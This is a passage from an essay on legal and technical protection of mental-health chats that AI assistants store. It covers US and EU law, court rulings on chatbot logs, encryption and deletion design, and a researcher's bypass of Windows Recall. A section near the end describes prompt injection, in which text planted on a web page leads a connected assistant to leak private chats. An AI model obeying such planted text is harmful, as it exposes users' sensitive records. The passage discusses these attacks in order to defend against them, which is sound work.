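The Act may cover an app that keeps everything on the device, depending on how "collect" is interpreted. The Act defines the word to include "infer, derive, or otherwise process consumer health data in any manner." This could mean that a company that writes software to score its users for depression has inferred something about them, even if the score never leaves the phone. It could also be read to exclude the company, because the inference happens on the user's phone and the company cannot reach the data. The second reading is more natural, since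 the right to deletion concerns the company's own records and network. But the first is plausible enough that a cautious developer would ask for consent before adding a score.

The Act has a gap for failing companies. Selling health data normally requires the user's signed authorization, but a transfer of assets in a merger or bankruptcy does not count as a sale if the buyer follows the Act. A deal like Character.AI's would therefore not need signed authorization from every user in Washington.

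Utah has a law for mental-health chatbots, the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025). It covers a chatbot if it holds conversations like those with a therapist and if its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. Suppliers of many companion apps and general assistants could argue that their products fall outside this definition.

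A supplier may not sell a Utah user's messages or identifiable health information, or share them with third parties. The law makes exceptions for health information, including one for contractors that the chatbot needs in order to work, who must follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules. Read literally, that exception does not cover messages unrelated to health, so it would be illegal to send a question about a recipe to an outside company's model, though lawmakers probably did not intend this. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation.

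The ban on selling and sharing does not apply if the chats stay on the user's phone. Utah's advertising rule still does, because it bars a supplier from using what someone types to choose which products to advertise to them, wherever that choice is made. An app that read Joanna's chats on her phone and showed her an advertisement for sleeping pills would break this rule even if the company received none of what she wrote. Other states could usefully copy this rule because it regulates what the software does with the chats.

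Newer state laws do less to protect the record itself. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, and a New York law passed in 2025 mainly cover telling people they are talking to an AI and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). The same group's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists nearly 100 state chatbot bills in 2026, and many of that year's bills include data rules. In Congress, lawmakers have proposed banning the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, according to Ofonagoro's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). The ban could stop some data brokers, but it would not protect a file on a laptop from anyone who can open it.

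### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about a person's mental health as a special category of personal data. Article 9 prohibits organizations from processing it unless an exception applies, and for a commercial assistant the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice reads the category broadly. In 2024 it held that details people enter when they order pharmacy medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. A note that someone has stopped taking an antidepressant would also count as health data.

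Article 2 exempts what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity." If Joanna lived in Spain, she could keep chats about her depression, her son and her manager on her laptop without asking anyone's permission. She would lose the exemption if she published them. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court refused it to a Swedish church volunteer whose web page about her colleagues said that one had injured her foot and was working half-time.

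The exemption covers the user, but a company that supplies the means for private record-keeping can still have duties if it is a controller, meaning that it decides why and how to process the data. A company can be a controller without seeing the data. In 2018 the court held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller of notes that members took while preaching door to door, even without access to the notes, because it organized and encouraged the preaching.

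An app maker therefore cannot escape the GDPR just by showing that it never receives the chats. But the Jehovah's Witnesses had their own purpose for the preaching, whereas a company that sells a program for running local models is more like the maker of a word processor, which does not decide what people write or why. Such a company is probably not a controller of its users' chats. It is less certain whether a developer is a controller if it chooses to have its app give each user a suicide-risk score. If the developer also receives statistics based on those scores, it is very likely a controller of at least that processing.

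If there is no controller, Joanna has nobody to ask for deletion, and nobody is bound by the GDPR's duty to secure her data. The regulation only encourages software makers to design for privacy. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will partly fill this gap from December 2027 by requiring makers of many digital products to protect stored data, for example with encryption, and to let users permanently remove it. Makers take on these duties by selling the product, so the duties can apply even if an app's maker never receives a chat. A delete button like Linky.AI's, which left the old conversation in the database, should fail the requirement for permanent removal.

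The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires a company to get consent before reading information stored on someone's phone, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. A company would need that consent to release an update that uploaded old chats to train a model.

### Police searches

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. Officers can still search without one in an emergency or if the owner agrees. A warrant should specify what officers are looking for, but they may have to look through a lot of other data to find it.

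Police often get chatbot conversations from users' devices. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Washington Post review that found such conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In many of those cases, the transcripts came from users' devices rather than from AI companies, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026). The real number of cases is probably higher, since much investigative evidence never becomes public.

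Police also ask the companies for user data. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but a tiny share of its users. Sometimes the company contacts law enforcement first, as it did in Florida when it told the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats.

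The law can give weaker protection against someone looking through a phone than against someone getting into an online account. The federal Stored Communications Act prohibits unauthorized access to messages that an online service holds. In *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012), a police dispatcher was fired after an officer's wife took the dispatcher's phone from an unlocked locker and showed its contents to the dispatcher's superiors. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover texts and photos stored on the phone. Laws against computer misuse may still apply to a partner who snoops, but whether the Act protected Joanna's chats would depend on where they were stored.

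EU law restricts police in a similar way. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that, except in urgent cases, police need approval from a court or independent authority before they try to access a suspect's phone if the search could reveal detailed information about the suspect's private life.

### Borders and forced unlocking

Border officers have more freedom than other police to search phones. Under a 2018 US Customs and Border Protection directive, officers could scroll through a traveler's phone without suspecting anything. To connect equipment and copy or analyze the contents, they needed reasonable suspicion or a national security concern. Federal appeals courts disagree about the limits. One ruled in 2019 that officers may search a phone without a warrant only for illegal material on the phone itself, and another upheld the directive's policy in 2021.

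The directive also limited officers to what was stored on the device, so they were supposed to disconnect it from the internet before searching it. This is one of the few situations in which the law protects data in the cloud more than data on a device. Officers could inspect a year of chats stored in a local app, but not the same chats in an online account unless the app had kept a copy on the phone.

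Whether the authorities can force someone to unlock a phone depends on the court and the type of lock. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and disclosing a passcode reveals something in one's mind. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to make a suspect disclose his password in 2019, but New Jersey's allowed such an order in 2020. One federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that officers could press a man's thumb to his phone to unlock it. Another held in January 2025 that forcing a suspect to unlock his phone with his thumb violated his rights, because it showed that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it.

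In the United States, a passcode is legally somewhat safer than a fingerprint. The protection for passcodes is weaker in the United Kingdom, where someone who defies a formal notice to unlock a device can go to prison for up to two years, or up to five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

### Lawsuits

Joanna is more likely to face a custody dispute than a police search. Under the US federal rules for lawsuits, each side can request relevant documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". State courts, which decide custody cases, have similar rules. Joanna's laptop is in her possession, so keeping the chats there doesn't protect them from such a request.

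Joanna could object that a request for her chats is too broad. A judge can limit the request to certain dates or topics, read the chats privately before deciding, or restrict who sees them. But once someone reasonably expects a lawsuit, they have to keep relevant evidence, including chats, and a judge can penalize them for destroying it. So Joanna might have to turn off a setting that deletes chats after 30 days.

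People who sue over psychological harm are especially exposed. TechSpot describes a teenager, R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms contributed to addiction and mental health problems. The defense obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyers later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta, saying they were concerned about putting him through a long trial. One of the lawyers said the messages did not affect the outcome.

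### Why a chatbot is not a therapist in court

A privilege is a right to keep certain conversations out of evidence. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognized one for psychotherapy in federal court. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, had about 50 sessions with a licensed clinical social worker after she shot and killed a man. The man's family sued and demanded the notes from those sessions. The court held that the privilege protects confidential communications with a licensed psychotherapist, including a social worker, for diagnosis or treatment.

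The justices' reasons were that therapy works only if patients can speak freely and that every state already had some form of the privilege. They also refused to let judges weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case, because a patient who cannot predict whether a conversation will stay secret has little reason to speak openly.

Joanna's chats about depression might resemble therapy sessions, but her assistant is not a licensed therapist and she is not its patient. *Against an AI Privilege*, by the law professor Ira Robbins, lists four features that recognized privileges share: a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a protected purpose, and a public benefit large enough to justify losing the evidence. Joanna's assistant lacks the first two whether it runs on her laptop or in the cloud. A chatbot that a therapist prescribes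 and supervises might have a better claim to privilege, as part of the therapist's treatment.

Patients can lose even the psychotherapist-patient privilege by making their own mental state an issue in a lawsuit, and many states have exceptions to it for custody cases.

### Rulings on chatbot logs

The most detailed ruling, *United States v. Heppner*, concerns legal advice. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff decided that prosecutors could read roughly 31 documents recording exchanges between Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, and Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative to work out his defense, and FBI agents had seized the documents at his home with a warrant.

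Rakoff gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply. Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. And Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from his lawyers, who had never told him to use it.

The second reason would have been much weaker if Heppner had used a model on his own computer, because no company would have received his words, but the first reason would still have defeated his claim.

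Rakoff also held that a document without privilege does not gain it when someone later gives it to their lawyer, and that Heppner had given up any privilege in what his lawyers told him by typing it into Claude. If other courts apply the same reasoning to therapy, a patient who pastes her therapist's advice into a cloud chatbot might lose protection for it, and showing the therapist her chats would not make them privileged.

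Other litigants have done better, as the table shows.

| Ruling | What the other side wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *In re OpenAI* (January 2026) | 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identities removed, for a copyright case | OpenAI had to produce them |
| *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026) | A defendant's exchanges with Claude | No protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (February 2026) | Details of how a woman without a lawyer had used AI in her lawsuit | Protected |
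| *Morgan v. V2X* (2026) | AI-assisted work by a person without a lawyer | Protected |
| New York state court, Nassau County (June 2026) | A user's ChatGPT records, from OpenAI | Protected |

The three protective rulings rest on the work-product doctrine, which shields material that people prepare for a lawsuit. In *Warner*, the judge also found the request late, irrelevant and disproportionate, according to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* (2026). In the New York case, Justice Rhonda Fischer treated the chats as legal research, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Someone who asks ChatGPT to help draft a legal argument may be able to rely on these decisions, but they would not protect what Joanna wrote at 1:40 in the morning, because she wasn't preparing for a lawsuit.

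In 2025 the court in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of people who had no part in the case. The Nation (2025) reported that the order covered even temporary chats, and raised concerns about survivors of sexual assault who had confided in ChatGPT. The general duty to preserve new chats ended that September. Neither order would have covered a record kept only on a user's device, which is one of the clearest legal advantages of local storage.

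### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that conversations with AI should have the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions such as threats to someone's life. OpenAI has an interest in this outcome, since such a privilege could spare it from handing over chats in lawsuits.

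The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a conversation with an AI privileged if the person would have had a privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional. The bill passed the House in February 2026, but a Senate committee held it in March, and it died in June (BillTrack50, 2026).

The bill's single sentence would have covered chats on a laptop as well as in the cloud. Joanna's messages about wanting to die would probably have qualified for protection, but her question about a school costume would not, so a judge might have had to sort through a year of chats. The bill also set no limits on what the company could do with the chats. Keeping a conversation from a court is hard to justify while the company can still use it for advertising, an objection the International Center for Law & Economics also raises.

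Robbins opposes any such privilege for now. He argues that people could hide ordinary evidence by passing it through a chatbot, and that companies could use the privilege to avoid scrutiny when their products cause harm. That could hurt families like Adam Raine's, although a well-drafted privilege would belong to the user and could pass to the family. Robbins also points out that a private diary isn't privileged. It would be odd for Joanna's thoughts to gain protection because she typed them into an assistant instead of writing them in a notebook.

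His claim that a privilege would do little to encourage openness is less convincing. He notes that people already confide in services without one, but many of them do not know that the privilege is missing. In a survey by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, 75% of respondents did not realize that police can subpoena conversations with chatbots, or were unsure, Tech Times UK reports. People may become more guarded as cases like R.K.C.'s become better known, and those who can't afford a therapist would lose the most.

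Robbins would instead have legislatures limit how long companies keep sensitive chats, require users' permission before training on them, and let judges supervise access in serious cases. That is a better starting point than a broad privilege because it would also restrain the companies. But limits on companies would not protect a record that only its user holds. Lawmakers could protect such records with a narrower rule requiring a judge to review mental-health chats privately and release only the passages necessary to the case, whether the chats are stored on a server or on someone's laptop.

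## Protections and how well they hold

Text that an assistant never saved cannot turn up in a backup, a stolen folder or a custody case. Storing less therefore keeps out more kinds of reader than any lock does, because someone who has the owner's passcode or controls her computer may be able to open whatever she can.

### Keeping less

An assistant can store less by offering temporary chats, not extracting notes from saved chats, or saving only what the user selects. Microsoft is testing the third approach in a Windows 11 app that lets people save selected content and search it later, without automatically recording their screens (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*).

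If Joanna's assistant kept only the conversations she chose to save, she would probably save the answer about the tax form, and perhaps one conversation that helped her through a bad week. She would be unlikely to save the one from 1:40 in the morning in which she wrote that she did not want to be alive.

Conversations that aren't stored can't be read by someone who gains access later, such as a thief, a former partner, a new owner of the AI company or an opposing lawyer in a lawsuit. They can still be exposed while they are happening, because a cloud model receives the words and malware already running on the device can copy them from the screen.

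According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, the app can store some data on the Mac, such as chat titles. A relative who saw only a title like "Stopping antidepressants suddenly" would still learn most of what the chat reveals.

Other software may also record a chat that the assistant never saved. Windows Recall, which saves pictures of the screen, could capture one. The messaging app Signal blocks Recall with a system flag meant for copy-protected content, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*, and the browser Brave has a similar protection. An AI assistant could use the same flag, but this works only as long as Windows keeps flagged content out of Recall.

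### Automatic deletion

Few people go back and delete old chats by hand, so a deadline does much of the work for them. Suppose again that someone has a 3% chance each year of getting into Joanna's device. If q is that yearly chance and t is the number of years a message stays there, then:

chance that someone finds the message = 1 − (1 − q)^t

A message kept for five years has a 14.1% chance of being exposed in a break-in. For one kept for 30 days, or about 0.08 years, the chance falls to 0.25%. The formula assumes that break-ins happen at random times, so it doesn't fit a former partner who looks every Sunday and would see each message before it expired.

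A deadline for deleting data has to cover any notes made from the data as well. In April 2026 OpenAI released Chronicle, which captured the screen to improve its coding agent's memory. Chronicle deleted the screenshots after six hours but saved its notes on them as unencrypted files, according to The Letter Two's *OpenAI's Chronicle looks a lot like Microsoft's Recall* (2026).

In August OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, an optional ChatGPT feature for Macs. It records clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps, and turns them into a memory that ChatGPT can search (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*). It takes no screenshots. The app deletes the raw records after 48 hours, but the memory notes remain in plain text until the user deletes them, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac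 activity*.

This is close to the worst way to divide the data for protection against theft. The notes are short, searchable and permanent, while two days of raw keystrokes would be tedious to read.

Data can also remain after a user deletes it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

### Erasing by destroying the key

A developer can encrypt each chat with its own random key before writing it anywhere. Destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, so the developer does not have to find and delete each one.

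An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a 256-bit encryption key. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys (about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷), and a machine that tested a trillion trillion of them a second would need about 3.7 × 10⁴⁵ years to try them all.

Destroying the key is difficult because the key is itself data. If an app keeps its chat keys in an ordinary database, a deleted key can survive in the write-ahead log just as a deleted message can. To guard against this, an app can encrypt the whole list of chat keys with a master key kept in a chip that can reliably erase it. The table shows how such an app could erase one chat.

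| Step | Master key in the chip | Lists of chat keys on the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | Old key | Old list, which includes the key to the unwanted chat |
| The app saves a new list without that key | Old key and new key | Old list and new list |
| The chip erases the old master key | New key | New list opens; any copy of the old list is useless |

An app that erased the old master key before saving the new list could lose every chat if the battery died in between. The extra work is slight, because the keys for 300 chats take up only 9,600 bytes.

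This method stops forensic tools, and anyone who later finds an old backup drive, from reading the conversations. It doesn't help if someone has already read or copied the text, and it doesn't protect copies that the app made without encryption. If Replika had encrypted its database this way but still written messages to its crash logs, the logs would have stayed readable.

### Keys that stay in the hardware

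A hardware-bound key never leaves the chip that created it. Programs send data to the chip, or to trusted software, to be encrypted or decrypted. Someone who copies the encrypted chats to another computer can't open them there, so this protects against a simple infostealer that only copies folders, and against anyone who finds a copied backup.

Malware that stays on the computer may not need the key if it can use the assistant to open the files. *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations* (Loupia, 2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let a malicious program already on the Mac take control of the app, read the conversation history and draw on the user's browser sessions. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 25, 2026, and a week later Apple announced tighter rules on permissions for Mac software.

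A hardware-bound key does little against a partner who knows the passcode, because the chip decrypts the chats for him too.

### A separate lock for the record

Unlocking a phone normally opens almost everything on it. An assistant app can require another identity check before showing old chats, which stops a thief who snatches an unlocked phone or a child who borrows a laptop. It doesn't stop a partner who knows the device's passcode if the check accepts that passcode as a substitute, so a separate code is better.

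Some app locks only cover the screen, so other programs can still read the files. A stronger lock keeps the files encrypted and makes the key available only after the user unlocks the app. Users probably wouldn't see the difference, so developers should state which kind they use.

The Duke study of 354 users found that people in distress consider extra login steps burdensome, and a lock that keeps someone from getting help at night would not be worth the added privacy. An assistant could let a user start a new chat without the code and ask for it only when they want to read old ones. It could save the new chat with a key that can encrypt but not decrypt, the same kind iPhones use for email attachments. The assistant would not have access to the user's history during the new chat unless they unlocked it.

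### Backups and notifications

Backups are among the copies of a chat that people most often forget. If a developer excludes chats from backups, someone who finds an old external drive or gets into a backup account can't read them there. This doesn't protect the chats from someone who has the phone, and they are lost if the phone breaks. An encrypted backup with its own password is usually a better compromise than no backup.

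An assistant's notifications can say "New message" and leave out the text, so that a colleague who glances at the user's phone can't read any of the conversation. The app's name may still reveal something if it belongs to a companion or mental-health service. Hiding the text would be a sensible default, since the user needs only one extra tap to read the message.

### Windows Recall and its first version

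Microsoft's Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and extracts the text, so that users can search for things they saw weeks ago. The pictures and text stay on the computer. Like a mental-state record, they are long, searchable and full of things the user never decided to keep. Recall is a good test of how well hardware keys, a separate lock and an enclave work together, because Microsoft has published the design and an outside researcher has attacked two versions of it.

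Microsoft presented Recall in May 2024 for a new line of computers. Researchers soon found that it did not encrypt its databases, as Thurrott's *Microsoft Details How it Made Windows 11’s Recall Feature More Secure* recounts. One of them, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool that extracted their contents. Disk encryption does little to stop such a tool while the owner is logged in.

Microsoft put Recall's launch on hold that June. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* promised "just in time" decryption, with Windows decrypting the pictures only when the user proved who they were.

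### How the redesign works

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new version of Recall, which is off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts each picture with a separate key and also encrypts the search index, which could otherwise reveal what the pictures contain. A security chip called the TPM protects the keys, and only code inside an enclave can use them. The enclave is an area of memory that even an administrator's programs can't read. Windows creates it with a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system and divides up the computer's memory.

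To search Recall, the user first passes a face or fingerprint check through Windows Hello, the system's login service. The enclave then searches the index, decrypts the matching pictures and releases them to the display program. After a while the permission expires and the user has to pass the check again. Recall also limits rapid repeated attempts, which slows down malware that tries to extract everything at once.

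Recall lets users exclude apps and websites, and its filter tries to leave out sensitive material such as passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers. Microsoft does not list health among its examples. A card number has a recognizable format, but the filter might not distinguish a sentence about being unable to get up from any other sentence, so excluding her assistant entirely would protect Joanna better.

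Microsoft had its own security team attack Recall's design for months and hired an outside company to test it. Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025.

### The 2026 finding

Hagenah then examined the new version. He judged the encryption sound and called the enclave "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. He found a weakness after decryption, when the enclave passes readable pictures and text to a display program that runs outside it without comparable protection. Once the user has passed the Windows Hello check, malware running under the same account could obtain the contents from that program without administrator rights.

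Hagenah compared the design of Windows Recall to a titanium vault door set in drywall. He said the fault lies in "sending decrypted content to an unprotected process for rendering", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*.

Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on March 6, 2026, and Microsoft closed the case on April 3. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, said the access Hagenah demonstrated was consistent with the intended protections and did "not represent a bypass of a security boundary". He also pointed to the time limit and the limits on repeated attempts.

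Microsoft has a reasonable case, because its 2024 description already treated the display program as untrusted, and Windows generally lets a program do what the person running it can do. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* agrees for much the same reason, arguing that Recall protects data exactly as the company always claimed.

But Microsoft also wrote in 2024 that the expiring permission "restricts attempts by latent malware" to take advantage of the user's own login. Hagenah argues that his tool does take advantage of that login. Microsoft's sentence may be defensible because "restricts" is a weaker claim than "prevents", but many users would have taken it to mean that latent malware would fail.

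iTnews reports a further finding that is harder to square with the design. Hagenah said he could extract screenshots and read some metadata without passing the Windows Hello check at all, although Microsoft had written that pictures were available only after it. He could also delete Recall's data without that check, which could destroy evidence an investigator needs.

A user mainly needs to know that malware on her computer may be able to read the record after she opens it. Whether any of this counts as a "vulnerability" matters more to Microsoft's security team, which uses the word to decide what it must fix.

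### Why data in use is hard to protect

Before a person can read encrypted text, one program has to decrypt it and another has to display it. During that time, the text is only as safe as the less secure of the two programs. This also applies when an assistant keeps its history in an enclave.

Hagenah recommends protecting the display program and tightening access to the data, according to Windows Report's *Windows Recall Security Concerns Return After TotalRecall Tool Release*. PC Gamer doubts that a complete fix is possible without rebuilding parts of Windows. A developer can still reduce the damage by having the assistant decrypt only the chat a user has opened, so that malware that reads the data at that moment gets one conversation instead of a year of them.

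Recall's enclave prevents other account holders on the same computer, or a thief who copies the drive, from reading the record. An infostealer that only collects files gets scrambled data. The enclave would not stop Joanna's former partner if he knew her Windows PIN, because Recall accepts the PIN as a fallback. Tech Newsday makes the same point about anyone with both the device and the PIN.

### Limits on what a connected assistant may read

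Limiting the assistant's permissions helps against prompt injection, whereas encryption doesn't, because the assistant that leaks the record has permission to read it. Limiting permissions also makes the assistant less likely to mention Joanna's medication in an ordinary email to Colin. It doesn't protect against a thief, a partner or an infostealer.

Assistants are getting access to more personal data. Since August 2026, Mac users have been able to let ChatGPT search years of their conversations in Apple Messages. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, notes that one person can grant this access without permission from anyone else in those conversations. If Joanna's sister turned the feature on, ChatGPT could read the texts Joanna sent her during the worst weeks of the spring, whatever settings Joanna had chosen.

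Computer History has better controls than many similar features. Users can pause it and list apps and websites to include or exclude. In company accounts, an administrator has to enable it and each employee has to agree separately, according to Constantin. An include list is safer for someone with a mental-state record to protect, because with an exclude list the feature would record a newly installed mood app until the user remembered to exclude it.

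OpenAI itself warns that giving a model this much context raises the risk of prompt injection, as Help Net Security reports.

A limit is dependable only if the software around the model enforces it. A model may not follow an instruction to keep notes private, and in Leong's tests, adding security rules to the instructions did not help. A developer could put mental-health chats in a separate area and turn off web browsing, email and other connections whenever the assistant opens it. Text planted on a web page could not then be used to extract those chats, because the assistant would never have access to both at once.

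The drawback of this separation is that Joanna could not ask the assistant to look through her bad weeks and draft an email to her doctor in one step. She would have to copy the relevant lines across herself, which would at least let her read them first. For any message the assistant sends on its own, a final screen showing the exact text and the recipient would prevent many of the remaining mistakes.

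### A psychiatric app designed to send nothing

*Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, April 2026) describes a phone app that applies several of these protections to mental health. The app suggests psychiatric diagnoses to clinicians and offers patients a guided self-assessment. "Zero-egress" means that no patient data leaves the phone.

The app runs three small language models (versions of Gemma, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2). Each reads the conversation and proposes a diagnosis with a confidence score. Software on the phone then weighs the three answers and checks whether the symptoms cited by at least two models meet the minimum criteria in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders. By design, the app opens no network connection while the models run, and it sends no crash reports or usage statistics.

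The app keeps conversations only in working memory unless the user chooses to save them. It encrypts saved sessions with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that scrambles text and reveals whether someone has altered it. The phone's secure enclave holds the keys and never exports them.

Bandara and colleagues did not test the privacy protection they designed. Their only measurement is response time, which they estimated from a video of one demonstration on an unidentified phone. The smallest model took 7.5 to 8 seconds to begin its answer, compared with 2.5 to 3 seconds for a cloud service. They did not time the three models together, although they recommend that arrangement for psychiatry. Together the models need about 5.7 gigabytes of working memory, nearly all that a 6-gigabyte phone has. They report in the abstract that accuracy was similar to that of an earlier server version, but the paper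 contains no accuracy results.

A privacy test would not be difficult. The Louisiana State researchers recorded companion apps' network traffic and then searched the phone's storage, and the same method would work here. Bandara and colleagues suggest using airplane mode in future speed tests, which would show that the app works offline. But an app can save data and send it later, so a tester should keep recording network traffic after the phone reconnects.

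The zero-egress promise also applies to only one of the app's modes. The app offers a faster cloud mode and lets clinicians connect their own OpenAI accounts. Bandara and colleagues write that the restriction is "not a configurable option", yet a clinician can choose another mode in the settings. A label under each answer helps by showing which mode produced it, but if the answer came from a server, the patient's words have already been sent there by the time the label appears.

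The paper's threat model covers cloud providers, interception of data in transit, identification through usage logs, and tampered model updates. It leaves protection against an attacker with physical access to the device to the operating system. This is common, but it excludes many of the people Joanna has reason to worry about. The omission also matters for the soldiers the paper presents as likely users. They fear that commanding officers will see their records, and an officer might be able to demand the phone itself.

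### What strong protection costs

A user who loses the only key loses the record, but any recovery method could also let someone else in. Microsoft says, for example, that Recall has a fallback PIN so that users do not lose their data if a fingerprint sensor breaks. Joanna could keep a recovery code on paper at a friend's house, which her former partner is unlikely to search. Most people would find losing old chats annoying and could accept that risk for a stricter lock. The loss would be more serious for someone who uses the record to follow her recovery or explain it to a doctor.

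Keeping less data may also make the assistant less helpful. A user who has to explain her separation and her medication again each month might give up, and an assistant without a record of earlier conversations could miss a warning sign. These effects are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how much memory improves support in a crisis.

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from chatbot histories that 22 people had donated, and varied the simulated users' tone and health knowledge. These users talked to an assistant with memory over 60 sessions. In two thirds of the 14,256 simulations, the user had a crisis after the first 30 sessions, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The rest had no crisis and served as a comparison.

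The researchers worked with three mental health professionals to judge whether the assistant's advice suited the user's stage of recovery. Advice was premature if, for example, the assistant pushed long-term plans on someone who still needed to calm down. Advice lagged if the assistant kept offering short-term coping techniques to someone ready to plan ahead.

The assistant gave 20.8% of its advice too early when the user did not mention the crisis again, compared with 14.9% when the user returned to it. Premature advice was about three times as common after a crisis as in similar calm stretches of the same conversations, and most common with users whose recovery had stalled.

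The assistant gave advice that the clinicians considered unproductive in only 1.8% of sessions. Much more often, it left out support they expected, such as following up or helping to plan the next step.

| Type of crisis | Omissions if the user did not mention it again | Omissions if the user returned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 82.7% of sessions | 66.8% |
| Self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 59.3% | 30.8% |

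These results weaken the argument that an assistant must keep everything to give good support, since this one had notes about the user and still often failed to follow up. They don't show how less memory would affect support, because the assistant had memory in every simulation. Omissions fell when the user raised the subject, so some people might get much of the benefit of memory by bringing up what matters themselves, though a person in a bad state may not manage that.

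The users were simulated and language models did the scoring, so the percentages may not carry over to real conversations. Min and colleagues also ask whether people want an assistant to bring up a past crisis. A check-in could prevent a relapse, or it could be an unwelcome reminder when someone is asking about something unrelated, such as taxes. Running the same simulations with no memory, a month of memory and full memory would give a better idea of what is lost when conversations are deleted after a set time.

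Until someone does this, a short note that the user writes and can edit seems a fair compromise. Joanna's could say that she has been depressed, that walking helps, and that she wants the assistant to suggest calling her doctor if she mentions suicide. The note would be more useful in a crisis than a year of transcripts, and would reveal much less to someone who found it.

### Joanna and the thief

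Suppose Joanna sets her assistant to delete chats after 30 days, except for a few she wants to show her doctor. She hides message text on the lock screen and locks the assistant with a code she uses for nothing else. She turns off the assistant's access to her email and texts, saves an encrypted copy of the chats she keeps, and leaves the password with a friend.

If a thief takes Joanna's locked phone from a café table, the passcode and encryption let the thief get very little from it. If the thief snatches the phone while she is using it, the separate code protects everything except the open chat. That code also protects her chats if the thief watched her type the phone's passcode earlier. Joanna can sign the phone out of the assistant from her laptop that evening, and she still has the chats she wanted for her doctor in the encrypted copy.

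### Joanna and her former partner

Her former partner is harder to keep out because he knows the passcode and his fingerprint may still be registered on her phone. The table compares what each measure does against him and against the thief.

| Measure | Thief who takes the phone | Former partner who knows the passcode |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting chats after 30 days | Leaves a month of chats at most | Leaves a month of chats, or more if he looks regularly |
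| Hiding message text on the lock screen | Stops new replies from appearing there | No effect once he unlocks the phone |
| App lock that accepts the phone's passcode | Works unless the thief saw the passcode | No effect |
| App lock with its own code | Works | Works unless he learns the code |
| New passcode and no old fingerprints | No effect if the phone is already unlocked | Stops him at the lock screen |
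| Signing out all other devices | Cuts off the stolen phone | Cuts off a tablet he signed in earlier |

Changing the passcode and removing his fingerprint would protect her most and take five minutes. She should do this first, because he could otherwise see her make the other changes. Then she can sign out every device she doesn't recognize, change the account password and set the separate code. Her laptop needs a new password too.

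If she were afraid of how he might react to being shut out, she would need advice from a domestic-abuse service before changing anything. If a custody case looks likely, she should ask a lawyer before letting any more chats expire.
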